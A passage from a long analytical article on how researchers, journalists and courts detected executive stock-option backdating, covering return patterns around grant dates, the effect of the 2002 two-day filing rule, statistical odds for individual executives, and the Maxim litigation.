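| Abnormal return after | 5.3 (<0.001) | 6.9 (<0.001) | −0.6 (0.65) |
| Predicted return before | −3.6 (0.002) | −5.2 (0.025) | 0.1 (0.97) |
| Predicted return after | 3.5 (0.003) | 5.7 (0.010) | 4.5 (0.07) |

Abnormal returns around grants made a few days off the anniversary followed much the same pattern as those around unscheduled grants. The pattern disappeared for grants made within a day of the anniversary, which is strong evidence that the freedom to choose a date had produced it.

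The results for predicted returns are less clear. Lie correctly noted that no coefficient on predicted returns differed significantly from zero under the tighter definition, but the last coefficient is 4.5, larger than the figure for unscheduled grants. With so few grants, the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect had disappeared. The evidence for the tighter definition therefore comes mainly from the abnormal returns.

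### Could executives forecast the market?

Lie attached three caveats to his conclusion, and the most serious was that executives might be able to predict the market. He cited *Are Insider Trades Informative?*, in which Lakonishok and Lee studied about a million trades that company insiders made in their own companies' shares between 1975 and 1995. The market did better in the year after managers had been buying heavily relative to selling. Its return over that year was about 11 percentage points higher after the most optimistic months than after the least optimistic ones, though the difference was only marginally significant.

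Lie's result concerns periods of days, however, and the study gives little reason to think that insiders can forecast over such short periods. Even at three months, insiders' trades had "little explanatory power" for market returns. For large companies, the kind in Lie's sample, managers' trades did not significantly predict returns even over a year. But insiders must hand over any profit from buying and selling within six months, so executives who were good at short-term forecasting would have had little chance to show it in these trades.

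Lakonishok and Lee also found that insiders tend to buy after the market has fallen. An executive with this habit might ask for options after a market decline, so predicted returns would be low before the grant even if the executive had not forecast the market. Lie replied that the executive gains nothing from this unless the market recovers. The habit also cannot explain the high predicted returns after the grant, which were more consistent across his samples than the low predicted returns before it.

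According to Heron and colleagues, the finance professors M. P. Narayanan and Nejat Seyhun argued in 2005 that managers have a detectable ability to forecast the market even in the short term, so the market's rise after grants was not necessarily evidence of backdating. Heron and Lie conceded that the 2005 results did not rule this out. Those results also did not show how much of the price pattern came from backdating and how much from other kinds of timing. Researchers could settle that only after the filing rules changed.

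Lie later objected to the forecasting explanation more bluntly on the podcast Oh My Fraud, asking why these executives were not working for a hedge fund if they could predict the market.

### What the plans allowed

Lie also would not say that retroactive dating violated the option plans. By his 2006 Senate testimony, he was firmer, saying that backdating violated any plan that required options to be granted at fair market value.

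Whoever was right about this, the statistics help separate innocent early dates from suspicious ones. A company that promises options in March and completes the paperwork in June under the March date has not used later prices to choose the date. Many such grants together would not produce a V-shaped price pattern. Lie's results suggest that some companies chose dates because of the price, which honest delays do not explain.

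Lie's test can detect that someone chose a grant date after seeing the share prices, but it cannot show whether that date came before or after the board's decision. Narayanan and Seyhun (2008), in *The Dating Game*, described a variant they called forward-dating, in which the company waits after the board has decided, watches the share price and then picks a grant date from the days that have passed. This also uses hindsight and would produce the same pattern in predicted returns.

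### An average cannot convict a company

Lie's last caveat was that aggregate evidence might be useless for identifying the companies involved. His regression supports this, because the market dip and recovery in the earlier example raised the probability of a real grant by only about two percentage points. An honest company will also sometimes grant options at a low point by luck. The paper named no companies. Lie tried to ask a few about their grant dates but told Stecklow that he could not get past the secretaries.

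Lie sent the paper to the SEC in 2004 and received a reply calling it interesting. He said on Oh My Fraud that he wrote to the agency after reading that it was investigating a company for what is now called spring-loading, because he thought the SEC was on the wrong track. An SEC official then called and asked for the underlying data. Lie sent spreadsheets on individual companies, some of which had repeated the pattern more often than others.

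## 2002–2007: the two-day filing rule and what it did to the pattern

In July 2002, two years before Lie sent his paper to the SEC, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 403 gave company insiders much less time to report dealings in their own company's shares. The change gave researchers a way to determine whether executives had chosen grant dates in hindsight or had been good at forecasting, a question Lie's test on market returns had left open.

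### What insiders had to file

Under Section 403, a company's officers and directors, and anyone who owned more than 10% of a class of its shares, now had to report a transaction before the end of the second business day after it. In its 2002 Federal Register notice, the SEC gave the example of a transaction on Tuesday 3 September, which the insider had to report by 5:30 p.m. on Thursday 5 September.

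The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shortened the deadline for Form 4, but alone it would have done little about options, because executives could still have reported many grants on the annual Form 5. The SEC closed this gap with a rule that required executives to report grants on Form 4, including those made when a company cancelled old options and issued new ones at a lower price. Both changes applied to transactions on or after 29 August 2002.

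Nothing in the SEC's notice suggests that the agency had backdating in mind. It gave the act's purpose as "immediate disclosure of insider transactions" and expected more transparent, efficient and liquid markets as a result. It asked for comments on the treatment of options, but its example was whether executives should have to hold them for six months, a question about short-term trading profits.

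The SEC allowed a little extra time under the two-day rule for certain trades whose date the insider does not select, such as some sales under a plan arranged in advance, because the insider might not hear about them in time. It did not mention executives choosing convenient grant dates there, as it probably would have if it had been worried about them. *Stock Options*, a report for Congress (Bickley and Shorter, 2008), likewise described the two-day rule and several other reforms as "not aimed at backdating per se".

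At first, insiders filed most of their ownership reports on paper. About 15% were filed electronically in August 2002 and about 38% in March 2003, according to the SEC's 2003 notice in the Federal Register. Electronic filing became compulsory on 30 June 2003, and the public could then read a form within minutes of the SEC receiving it. A company with a website also had to post the form there by the end of the next business day and keep it up for at least a year.

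### Why a deadline could test for hindsight

Backdating requires a gap between the recorded grant date and the day the SEC receives the form. Before the two-day rule, that gap could be eleven months. Under the rule, a committee that decides on a grant on Thursday and files the form that afternoon can record Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday as the grant date and still be on time. If it records a date three weeks earlier, the form is visibly late.

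The value of the gap is easy to estimate. If a share price moves at random, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per day, then a committee that can look back $L$ trading days will find a price below the current one by an average of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With $\sigma = 2\%$, this is 0.8% for one day and 1.4% for two days. For a year, it is roughly 20%, though compounding makes the formula less exact over that period. At a share price of $30, a two-day choice on 100,000 options is worth about $40,000 and a one-year choice about $600,000.

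An executive who expects good news next week can profit from options granted and reported today. The same is true when a company holds back good news until after a grant. So if foresight or timed news had produced the V in share prices, a shorter filing deadline should have made little difference to it. Among grants made after August 2002, the V should also have been about the same whether the company filed promptly or late.

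Economists call this a natural experiment, meaning that an outside event changes one possible cause of a pattern and leaves the others roughly as they were. The comparison is more trustworthy because the SEC apparently did not adopt the rule in response to backdating. If it had acted because backdating was unusually common in 2002, some of the later decline might have happened anyway.

### Before and after August 2002

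Heron and Lie used the forms insiders filed with the SEC to collect 3,735 unscheduled, at-the-money grants made to chief executives between 29 August 2002 and 30 November 2004. For the earlier period, they used the part of Lie's sample that began in January 2000. That sample covered only companies in the ExecuComp database, which are fairly large, so they split the new grants by whether the company was in the database.

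| Average abnormal return | Large companies, before the rule | Large companies, after the rule | Smaller companies, after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days up to and including the grant date | −5.61% | −1.03% | −1.79% |
| Grant date | −0.80% | −0.26% | −0.43% |
| Next day | 1.26% | 0.27% | 0.82% |
| First 5 days after | 2.52% | 0.56% | 2.29% |
| First 30 days after | 3.67% | 0.99% | 3.85% |
| Number of grants (approximate for smaller companies) | 1,647 | 1,578 | 2,158 |

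At the large companies, the fall before the grant shrank by about 80% and the rise over the following 30 days by about 73%. Both changes are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The pattern had been growing stronger every few years before the rule, and might have continued to do so without it.

The two samples come from different sources, which probably makes the drop look smaller than it was. Lie inferred the earlier grant dates from expiry dates, and any errors would have made the earlier V look shallower. The calmer markets of 2003 and 2004 are a more serious concern, but they cannot explain the whole drop. The depth of the V is proportional to volatility, so volatility would have had to fall by about four-fifths from its level when the internet bubble was bursting, and it fell much less.

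The last column shows that share prices at smaller companies still rose by 3.85% in the 30 days after a grant. This was slightly more than at large companies before the rule, perhaps because small companies' shares are more volatile. Heron and Lie had no earlier figures for the smaller companies, so the comparison cannot show how much the rule changed the pattern there.

Other samples give a somewhat smaller drop. Narayanan, Schipani and Seyhun (2007), in *The Economic Impact of Backdating of Executive Stock Options*, report that the average return in the 30 days after a grant fell from 3.4% before the act to 1.6% after it. A later study, *Stock Option Grants*, found that the 30-day abnormal return after executive grants was 6% before the act, 2.4% after it and 1.2% after the SEC tightened its pay disclosure rules in 2006. Across the three studies, the post-grant return fell by between a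 half and three-quarters.

A fall in backdating may not explain all of this change. *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on the Timing Manipulation* (Collins, Gong and Li, 2005) found that apparent backdating fell greatly, but that other kinds of timing declined too, although Heron and Lie argued that the new deadline gave them no reason to. Companies stopped making unscheduled grants opportunistically after bad news and made fewer unscheduled grants just before good news. They also stopped delaying good news until after scheduled grants. This makes sense, because a shareholder who can read about a grant two days later is well placed to notice when a favourable announcement follows it. Since these other kinds of timing also declined, the before-and-after comparison by itself gives something like an upper limit on how much of the old pattern came from backdating.

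### The later grants sorted by filing lag

Sorting the later grants by filing lag avoids much of this problem, because all of them were subject to the same rule. Narayanan and colleagues credit Narayanan and Seyhun's 2005 working paper with proposing the test. In that paper, which covered grants from 1992 to 2002, the average filing lag was 170 days. The stock price fell in the ten days before the grant and rose in the ten days after it for 28% of the grants reported within 25 days, 32% of those reported after 26 to 125 days and 34% of those reported later still. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance would produce this pattern about 25% of the time. The differences are modest, but they are in the direction that backdating implies.

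The two-day rule made filing lags a much better test for backdating, because a long lag after August 2002 meant that someone had missed a deadline. Before then, companies had months to file, so a long lag may only have meant that they used the time the rules allowed.

Heron and Lie divided their 3,735 grants into four groups, counting the lag in trading days from the day whose closing price matched the exercise price:

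| Filing lag | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant date | Next day | First 30 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one day | 670 | −0.35% | 0.28% | 0.27% |
| Two days | 1,857 | −1.18% | 0.69% | 1.85% |
| Three days | 546 | −1.81% | 0.78% | 2.57% |
| More than three days | 663 | −3.14% | 0.46% | 7.31% |

About three-quarters of the grants in the three-day group met the deadline when counted from the date on the form. They fell into this group because some companies set the exercise price at the previous day's close, and Heron and Lie moved the grant date back by a day in those cases. Overall, 21% of the grants broke the two-day rule.

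The fall in price before the grant and the rise after it both get larger with each increase in the filing lag, which foresight or timed news would not lead us to expect. The length of the rise also fits backdating, since it lasts about as long as the hindsight available to whoever chose the date. In the two-day group, most of the reliable movement falls on the grant date and the following day, and there is almost none in the second week. In the group that filed latest, prices kept rising for weeks.

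Heron and Lie wrote that the pattern had "completely vanished" for grants filed within a day, which is a bit stronger than their figures support. The 0.27% return has a p-value of 0.72, which implies a standard error of about 0.76 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from −1.2% to 1.8%. That range rules out a return near the latest filers' 7.31%, but it does not clearly distinguish the prompt filers from those who took two days. Even the prompt filers' next-day return of 0.28% was close to significant (p = 0.055), and a company that files a day later still has one day of hindsight. The steady progression across all four groups is more convincing than the near-zero result in one of them.

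If executives grant options because good news is coming, the share price should keep rising after the company reports the grant. When Heron and Lie lined up the same grants by filing date instead of grant date, the pattern largely disappeared. The latest filers' shares had risen 7.31% in the 30 days after the recorded grant date, but the gains came mostly before the companies reported the grants to the SEC, and average returns on the filing date and the next three days add up to about zero.

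Spring-loading, or granting options just before good news, might produce a similar pattern if the grant were hidden until the news was out. The filing lag cannot rule this out for the latest filers. But spring-loading would not explain why their shares had fallen by 3.14% before the grant, and hiding the grant would be pointless for the many who filed on the second day.

Trading volume is another hint of backdating. Yermack had found no unusual trading around grants in the early 1990s, but in the later sample, volume was about 8% to 13% above normal on the grant date, after adjusting for total market volume, the day of the week and earnings or dividend announcements. Outsiders didn't yet know about the grants, so the grants probably didn't cause the trading. Heron and Lie thought it more likely that heavy trading had moved the price and that companies afterward picked those days for their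 prices.

Narayanan and Seyhun found the same relation between returns and filing lags after the rule took effect, using a far larger sample of 638,000 grants that ran to the end of 2004 and also included executives below the top level. The effects were largest for big grants that companies reported more than a month late. According to Narayanan and colleagues, shares rose by about 15% in the 30 days after late grants of 100,000 to 500,000 options, and by about 25% after late grants of more than 500,000. About 58% of the companies that made these large late grants had a market value below $100 million. Only 28% of the grants were scheduled, compared with 51% in the full sample, even though a grant counted as scheduled if it was made in the same month as the year before.

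### Caution after Enron, cheap shares and the rise after filing

Companies had other reasons to behave better after 2002. Enron collapsed in December 2001 and WorldCom the following summer, and investors began to watch executives more closely. Heron and Lie accepted that this may have contributed to the weaker pattern, but pointed out that it does not explain why the pattern was so much stronger among late filers in the same period.

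The link between returns and filing lags supports the view that backdating produced the V, because a general rise in caution would not by itself create that link. But it does not prove that the rule caused the decline. A company that had become scrupulous after Enron would both file on time and avoid backdating, so prompt filing may partly be a sign of honesty rather than its cause. The comparison also cannot show when the decline began, because it pools 32 months before the rule with 27 months after it.

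The shape of the remaining pattern is better evidence that the deadline itself mattered. If companies had only become more honest, fewer would have backdated, but those that did would still have looked back for weeks. The average V would then have become shallower but not much narrower. Among the two-day filers, it became both shallower and narrower, with the clearest movements on the grant date and the day after. This suggests that some companies still chose convenient dates but had only a few days to choose from.

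The prompt filers' shares had barely fallen before their grants, which counts against another innocent explanation of the V. This explanation is that committees like to grant options after the share price has dropped, perhaps because the options then seem cheap or because executives need encouragement. Honestly dated grants could then follow a fall, and a later recovery would complete the V. If committees had this habit, though, the same fall should appear before grants that were filed promptly.

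Heron and Lie (2009) later returned to the point in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, using a sample of 39,888 grants. Their method counts any excess of grants with better returns after the grant date than before it, so it would also pick up honest grants made after a fall and followed by a recovery. For grants filed within a day, the estimate was only 0.3%. Honest grants of this kind therefore seem to explain very little of the pattern, at least among companies that filed promptly. Late filers might have been more inclined to grant options after a fall, but it is hard to see why.

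In the two-day group, shares rose by an average of 0.26% on the third day after the grant date (p = 0.002), which backdating could not explain. The form was already with the SEC by then, so nobody could have chosen the grant date knowing that day's price. Heron and Lie suggested that some investors had learned from the earlier research that prices tend to rise after grants, and bought shares when they saw the filing. But when they checked trading volume for that day, it was 0.4% above normal, which is indistinguishable from zero.

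Chance may be the better explanation. This was the only one of 16 averages on or just after the filing date that was significant at the 1% level, though its p-value is low enough to leave some doubt about chance even after allowing for 16 tests. A little spring-loading could also explain it. Either way, the average is small compared with the returns that depend on the filing lag.

Scheduled grants provide a final check. Heron and Lie found at most a weak pattern around grants that met Lie's strict definition of scheduled, before and after the rule. At large companies before the rule, the only statistically significant return close to the grant was a 0.6% fall on the grant date, which they thought a few misclassified grants might explain.

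### Late filings and the choice that remained

The rule worked only as well as companies obeyed it, and at first many did not. In their 2009 paper, Heron and Lie give the share of grants to top executives that companies reported on time:

| Period | Filed on time |
|---|---|
| 29 August to 31 December 2002 | 66% |
| 2003 | 71% |
| 2004 | 81% |
| 2005 | 87% |

The University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*, an account of Narayanan and Seyhun's study, puts the average reporting lag at nearly 18 days in 2002 and just over eight in 2004. About 10% of the grants in the study were reported more than a month late. An executive who received options on a million shares of a typical company and reported them 30 days late could add about 8%, or $1.2 million, to their value.

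Some of the lateness was surely ordinary disorganisation, especially in the first months. But the form was short, and from May 2003 the SEC had a website that made it easier to complete. Heron and Lie found that when other executives received options on the same day as the chief executive, they also filed on the same day as the chief executive in 91% of cases. The figure was still 78% when the chief executive filed at least ten days after the grant. Companies evidently handled the forms together, so the delays do not look like the result of individual executives forgetting to file. A slow legal department or a committee choosing dates could explain the delays, but a slow legal department would not make share prices rise after the recorded date.

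The deadline made long backdating visible on a public form, but this was useful only if somebody acted on it. Companies had to disclose late filers in their proxy statements, and late filers faced little other risk. Alan Dye, a lawyer who specialised in these filings, called the risk of an SEC case "extremely remote". Heron and Lie quote him as saying that since 2001 the agency had pursued late filers only as part of cases about something more serious. Bickley and Shorter cite a later count of six late filers whom the SEC had pursued since August 2002, mostly within larger investigations.

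Bickley and Shorter also report that Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, searched hundreds of thousands of filings from January 2004 to June 2006 and found about 6,000 grants that were reported late and had questionable timing. Its analysts could not say how many companies had backdated on purpose. SEC officials replied that late filing was mainly a problem at smaller companies with weaker internal controls. This fits the stronger price pattern at those companies but offers little reassurance about it.

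Companies that met the deadline could still choose among three closing prices. Half of the grants in Heron and Lie's sample were reported to the SEC exactly two trading days after the grant date. Heron and Lie saw this as tentative evidence that some companies were using the whole window to choose a price, though many people leave paperwork until the last day anyway.

Forward-dating, in which the executive picks a date after the board's decision, was also possible within the two-day deadline. The executive could wait until the price had risen for two days, record the day before the rise as the grant date, and file at once. Narayanan and colleagues predict that this should make a two-day lag more common when the price has fallen before the grant date, and a price rise more common afterwards. Narayanan and Seyhun found both patterns among prompt filers. However, ordinary backdating by two days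 would produce much the same patterns, so the result is stronger evidence that people exploited the two-day window than evidence of which method they used.

By 2006 few people disputed that backdating had become rarer. The audit regulator, PCAOB (2006), told the Senate that rule changes appeared to have reduced suspiciously timed grants, and Heron and Lie later estimated that the manipulated share of unscheduled, at-the-money grants fell from 23% before the two-day rule to 10% after it. They had already proposed curbing the remaining backdating by requiring companies to report grants on the same day or the next. Lie again argued for same-day electronic filing before the Senate, noting that some companies already managed it. According to Bickley and Shorter, the heads of the SEC and the tax authority questioned whether further measures were needed.

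## 2006–2009: from an average pattern to named companies

Until March 2006, the academic evidence did not implicate anyone in particular. "We are not the police", Narayanan told Stecklow. Investigators, journalists and shareholders wanted to know which companies had backdated options, but the tests that had revealed the practice could not identify individual companies.

Small samples made it hard to identify individual companies. Lie had averaged thousands of grants, but a single chief executive may have only six. If a share moves by 2% a day, its average return over the 30 days after six grants has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the rise of almost 4% that Lie had found. Many honest executives would therefore have shown a larger rise than Lie's average by chance.

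A test for one executive therefore has to be based on a pattern rarer than a good average, such as grant dates that repeatedly fall among the best of the year. It must also account for the number of executives examined, because among thousands, someone will always be remarkably lucky.

### Ranking the days of the year

The Wall Street Journal began with a list of companies whose shares had risen sharply after option grants, which Lie compiled at its request. According to CNNMoney's *A study in CEO greed* (2006), his data contained six strong suspects. Forelle and Bandler then examined every grant made to the top executives of a number of companies from roughly 1995 to mid-2002.

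They ranked the 252 or so trading days of a year by how the share price changed over the next 20 trading days, from the largest gain to the largest fall. On 8 October 1998, for instance, Affiliated Computer Services (ACS) recorded a grant to Jeffrey Rich, then its president. Its shares rose 60.2% over the next 20 trading days, the largest 20-day gain of the year, so that date ranked first. If grant dates are unrelated to the share price, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of rank $r$ or better is $r/252$.

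For an executive with three grants in three different years, each on the best day of its year, the chance is

$$\left(\frac{1}{252}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{16{,}003{,}008},$$

or about 1 in 16 million. Less perfect records require a count of all the patterns at least as extreme as the one observed. John Emerson, a statistician at Yale, wrote a program to do this. Forelle and Bandler's article gives these odds:

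| Company | Executive | Some of the grants | Odds by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Jeffrey Rich | All six on one of the four best days of the year | 1 in 300 billion |
| Vitesse Semiconductor | Louis Tomasetta | Eight of nine just before rises of 10% or more | 1 in 26 billion |
| Comverse Technology | Kobi Alexander | One at the bottom of a one-day fall of 13% | 1 in 6 billion |
| UnitedHealth | William McGuire | Three at the lowest price of the year | 1 in 200 million or longer |
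| Brooks Automation | Robert Therrien | One on a day when the shares fell over 20% | 1 in 9 million |

McGuire's grants were too numerous and complicated for the program, so the UnitedHealth figure is an estimate, which Emerson considered conservative.

Forelle and Bandler ranked days by the stock's return over the following 20 days because nobody approving a grant on the day could have known that return. They conceded that the choice of 20 days was arbitrary. Yermack and Lie thought it was reasonable for detecting backdating by days or weeks, since a year of later trading would have obscured the effect. Yermack also warned against treating the odds as precise, because they depend on assumptions about which dates count as favourable.

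A pattern of grant dates can be very unlikely to occur by chance without earning an executive a large extra sum. Rich would have made only about 15% less if his options had been priced at the average share price for the year of each grant.

At Brooks, which had the shortest odds of the five, the filings were stronger evidence than the statistics. Therrien signed a report to the SEC on 7 June 2000 that listed other option-related actions he had taken on 31 May, but no grant. In August, Brooks reported a grant to him dated 31 May, when the shares closed at $39.75, before rising more than 30% the next day. The two directors who oversaw Therrien's grants each received 20,000 options at the same price, though directors normally received their grants in July. The share price was $61.75 on the July grant date, so the earlier date was worth $440,000 to each of them.

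Rich attributed his dates to "blind luck", but a spokeswoman for ACS said the company had granted options on a natural dip in the share price. UnitedHealth's contract with McGuire let him choose the dates of his own grants by telling the chairman of the compensation committee. Comverse first defended its grants, then announced a review after the Journal asked about the dates, and within days said it expected to restate its accounts.

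### A flaw in the counting

*Just Lucky?*, a working paper listed by the consulting firm Brattle, proposes a test for individual companies. According to its abstract, the Journal's method has a flaw that could distort the odds in practice, but the abstract does not specify it. Anyone who tries to reproduce Rich's odds will find at least one flaw.

Rich's ranks were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. With 252 trading days in each grant's year, six grants can fall in $252^6$ ways, or about 256 trillion. If we sort the ranks in each pattern from best to worst, 864 patterns equal or beat Rich's at every position, which gives odds of 1 in 296 billion. The Journal very probably arrived at its figure of 1 in 300 billion this way.

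This rule leaves out patterns that are just as suspicious. An executive with two grants might have ranks of 1 and 10. Of the 63,504 possible pairs, 19 are at least as good at both positions, so the method gives odds of 1 in 3,342. Ranks of 2 and 2 are surely more remarkable, and the method would give them longer odds, but they are not among the 19 because 2 is worse than 1. Counting every pair with odds at least as long brings the total to 30, so chance produces odds of "1 in 3,342" or longer about once in 2,117 cases.

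The same correction for Rich's six grants raises the count from 864 to 4,508 and shortens the odds to about 1 in 57 billion. A fivefold error is large for a published probability, but correcting it makes no practical difference to whether luck could explain his grants.

### How many executives could have looked this lucky

Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues, economists at the consulting firm NERA, objected that some patterns that look extremely unlikely are to be expected. If enough people play a lottery, somebody wins, and it would be a mistake to accuse the winner of cheating just because winning was so unlikely.

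The Journal's procedure was open to this objection. Lie had selected companies because their shares rose after grants, and the Journal then measured how unusual those rises were. An honest calculation has to include all the executives whose grants were in the pool before the selection. If there were $N$ of them and each had a probability $p$ of matching the pattern by luck, the chance that at least one did is

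$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np,$$

where the approximation holds as long as $Np$ is small.

The database Lie used covered just over 2,000 companies at a time. The table assumes 10,000 executives, probably more than he could have searched, and includes some simpler patterns for comparison.

| Pattern | Odds for one executive | Chance that at least one of 10,000 matches it |
|---|---|---|
| One grant, on the best day | 1 in 252 | Almost certain; about 40 would |
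| Two grants, both on the best day | 1 in 63,504 | 1 in 7 |
| Three grants, all on the best day | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| Brooks | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 900 |
| UnitedHealth | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Comverse | 1 in 6 billion | 1 in 600,000 |
| Vitesse | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 2.6 million |
| ACS | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 30 million |

All five of the Journal's cases remain statistically significant after the correction, but the sort of evidence a reader might find in one company's share chart, such as a single grant at the low point of the year, or even two, does not.

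The result for Brooks has the smallest margin. If the counting flaw inflated its odds as much as Rich's, 1 in 900 becomes about 1 in 180. Trying several window lengths and keeping the most damning one would require a further discount. Even so, the Journal's original figure for Brooks would weaken to the conventional 5% standard only if the search had covered 450,000 executives.

### Honest dates need not be random

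Comolli and colleagues objected, more persuasively, that random dates are the wrong benchmark. A company might prefer to grant options when it thinks its shares are undervalued. It might also promise employees options for meeting a production deadline, then grant them around the time it publicly announces the achievement. In either case, the share price could rise more often after honest grants than after random dates.

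An error in the benchmark compounds with every grant. Suppose an honest company's grants are $k$ times as likely as random dates to land on the best days. A lucky record of $n$ grants is then up to $k^n$ times as likely. If $k$ is 2, the odds of Rich's six grants could go from 1 in 300 billion to 1 in 4.7 billion. If $k$ is 4, they could go to 1 in 73 million, which is still 1 in 7,300 after allowing for 10,000 executives. But Tomasetta had nine grants, so with $k = 4$ his odds could go from 1 in 26 billion to 1 in 99,000. Among 10,000 executives, there would then be about a 1 in 10 chance that somebody would match him, which makes Vitesse look less extraordinary.

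So the Journal's odds depend heavily on whether honest companies could have chosen dates that well, and they probably could not. Granting options after a fall improves the ranks only if the price then recovers within a month, and a board that thinks its shares are cheap is often wrong. ACS shares had fallen 28% in the 20 trading days before Rich's October 1998 grant, but the directors could not have known from that fall that a 60% rise would follow.

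Heron and Lie's figures for grants reported within a day also count against a large $k$, since the average rise over the next 30 days was only 0.27%. If boards were good at spotting low points, the rise after these grants should have been larger. However, an average cannot rule out that a particular board was unusually skilled.

The NERA economists suggested another innocent reason for the price rises. In closing paragraphs reproduced by the law blog Delaware Litigation, they argued that investors might treat news of a grant as a signal to buy and push up the price. That could happen once companies had to report grants within two days, but it cannot explain the cases in the Journal's article, because investors usually learned of those grants months later. ACS reported the October 1998 grant ten months after its recorded date, long after the 20-day rise was over.

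### Why 1 in 1,000 is not the chance of innocence

The Journal's figures answer the question of how often luck would produce a pattern like this. Readers naturally want to know how likely it is that this executive was honest, given the pattern. The answer also depends on how common backdating is and how often backdaters produce such a pattern:

$$P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pattern})=\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{honest})\,P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{honest})\,P(\text{honest})+P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{backdated})\,P(\text{backdated})}$$

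In a hypothetical group of 10,000 executives, 100 received backdated options. A certain pattern appears for 1 in 5 of those 100 and for 1 in 1,000 of the honest executives. We should then expect the pattern for 20 executives who received backdated options and about 10 honest ones. About a third of the executives with the pattern would be innocent, even though it appears for only 1 in 1,000 honest executives.

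If a pattern has odds of 1 in 9 million, like those for Brooks, we would expect only 0.0011 matches by luck among 9,900 honest executives, compared with the same 20 backdaters. The probability that an executive with the pattern was just lucky is therefore about 1 in 18,000.

But the calculation so far assumes that honest dates are random. Suppose ten of the honest executives worked at companies with a legitimate practice that produced good dates as often as backdating did. Two of them would show the pattern, alongside the 20 backdaters, so about 1 in 11 people with the pattern would be innocent. That share would barely change if the odds under chance were 1 in 300 billion instead of 1 in 9 million, because luck would already explain almost none of the cases. The remaining doubt is about other explanations, and resolving it requires looking at minutes, emails and filings like the ones at Brooks.

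### Merrill Lynch's comparison goes to court

In May 2006, analysts at Merrill Lynch published a cruder test of the chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. They took the return on a company's shares in the 20 days after each grant, converted it to a yearly rate, and compared it with the return for the calendar year. If nobody had chosen the grant dates for their share prices, the two returns should have been about the same.

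At Maxim Integrated Products, shares rose by an average of 14% in the 20 days after grants to management. Merrill Lynch annualized this to 243% and compared it with an annual return of 29%. Walter Ryan, a Maxim shareholder, sued its directors in Delaware that June over nine grants to John Gifford, the company's founder and chief executive. Chandler (2007), in *Ryan v. Gifford*, described the 29% as the market's return, but under the method the opinion quotes, it was probably the return on Maxim's own shares.

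It is not clear where the 243% came from. A year has about 12.6 periods of 20 trading days, so multiplying 14% gives 176% a year, and compounding it gives about 420%. Merrill Lynch may have annualised each grant or each year separately before averaging.

Either way, annualising makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If one grant is followed by a 10% rise over 20 days and another by a 10% fall, their average return is zero. Compounded over a year, the rise becomes a gain of 232% and the fall a loss of 73%, so noise alone produces an average gain of about 79%. Multiplying the 20-day return by 12.6 instead avoids this bias, but it also multiplies the random error by 12.6.

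A fairer comparison uses returns over 20 trading days. A return of 29% a year is about 2% over that period, so Maxim's shares did about 12 percentage points better than usual after grants. If the shares moved by 4% a day, which is plausible for a chip company in those years, the average over nine grants has a standard error of about 6 points. Luck would produce an excess of two standard errors perhaps once in 40 tries. That is suspicious for one company chosen in advance, but it is much weaker evidence against a company that stood out in a search through a whole index.

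The dates themselves may have been better evidence, but nobody can put a meaningful probability on the pattern without a fixed definition of a good date and a full list of Gifford's grants. In one passage, Chandler wrote that every challenged grant came at the lowest price of its month or year. The chance of picking the lowest of 21 trading days at random nine times in a row is about 1 in 800 billion. But elsewhere in the opinion he described the same grants more loosely, as falling on unusually low days or just before sharp rises, and Ryan's side had selected which grants to challenge.

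The directors had asked Chandler to dismiss the case before any evidence was gathered. At that stage, a judge accepts the alleged facts as true and draws reasonable inferences from them. Because Ryan was suing on the company's behalf without first asking its board to do so, the complaint also had to give specific facts to justify skipping that step. The directors argued that it contained only statistical abstractions. Chandler replied that the court "need not be blind to probability" and could reasonably infer knowing manipulation when the alternative was improbable good fortune.

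Chandler acknowledged that Merrill Lynch's report did not establish that Maxim had backdated options, and Merrill Lynch itself had taken no position on the question. The complaint also identified specific grants, the wording of the option plans and what Maxim had told its shareholders. Chandler found these details, together with the irregular timing of the grants, enough to let the case continue. He dismissed the claims arising before 11 April 2001, when Ryan became a shareholder, which by the directors' count removed seven of the nine grants. Donna Conrad, who had owned Maxim shares since 1997, later joined as a plaintiff.

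The investigation that followed did not confirm what Merrill Lynch's comparison had suggested about grants to management. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ryan v. Gifford* (2009), the plaintiffs reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages and took numerous depositions. They concluded that Maxim had backdated options for outside directors, ordinary employees and new hires. But they could not find enough evidence that it had done so for its officers, whose grants had all gone through the compensation committee. Those officers included Gifford, whose grants were the subject of Ryan's original complaint.

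A one-director committee set up by Maxim reached a similar conclusion. It found that Gifford and the chief financial officer had helped choose dates for other people's options, either with hindsight or before the approval process was complete. Ordinary employees' quarterly grants had been dated at uniquely low prices. Maxim added more than $700 million in pre-tax charges to its accounts for 1997 to 2005.

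Using the statistic, the plaintiffs had therefore found a company that did misdate options, though they may not have identified the right grants. It is also possible that somebody backdated the officers' grants without leaving a trace. The court never decided, because the parties settled. On 2 January 2009, Chandler approved a $28.5 million payment to Maxim. Insurers paid $21 million, Gifford $6 million and three other directors the rest. Gifford also gave up all his outstanding options.

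### Screening 4,000 companies

Rick Edelson and Scott Whisenant, of the University of Houston, took the problem of multiple comparisons more seriously. They tested every company for which they had enough data, 4,008 in all, instead of starting with suspects. According to GLG's *How Stock Option Backdating Can Be Detected* (2009), their own summary of the study, the test calculates the probability that a company's entire pattern of grants would be so favourable by chance. They used a very strict threshold, flagging a company only if that probability was below 0.05%.

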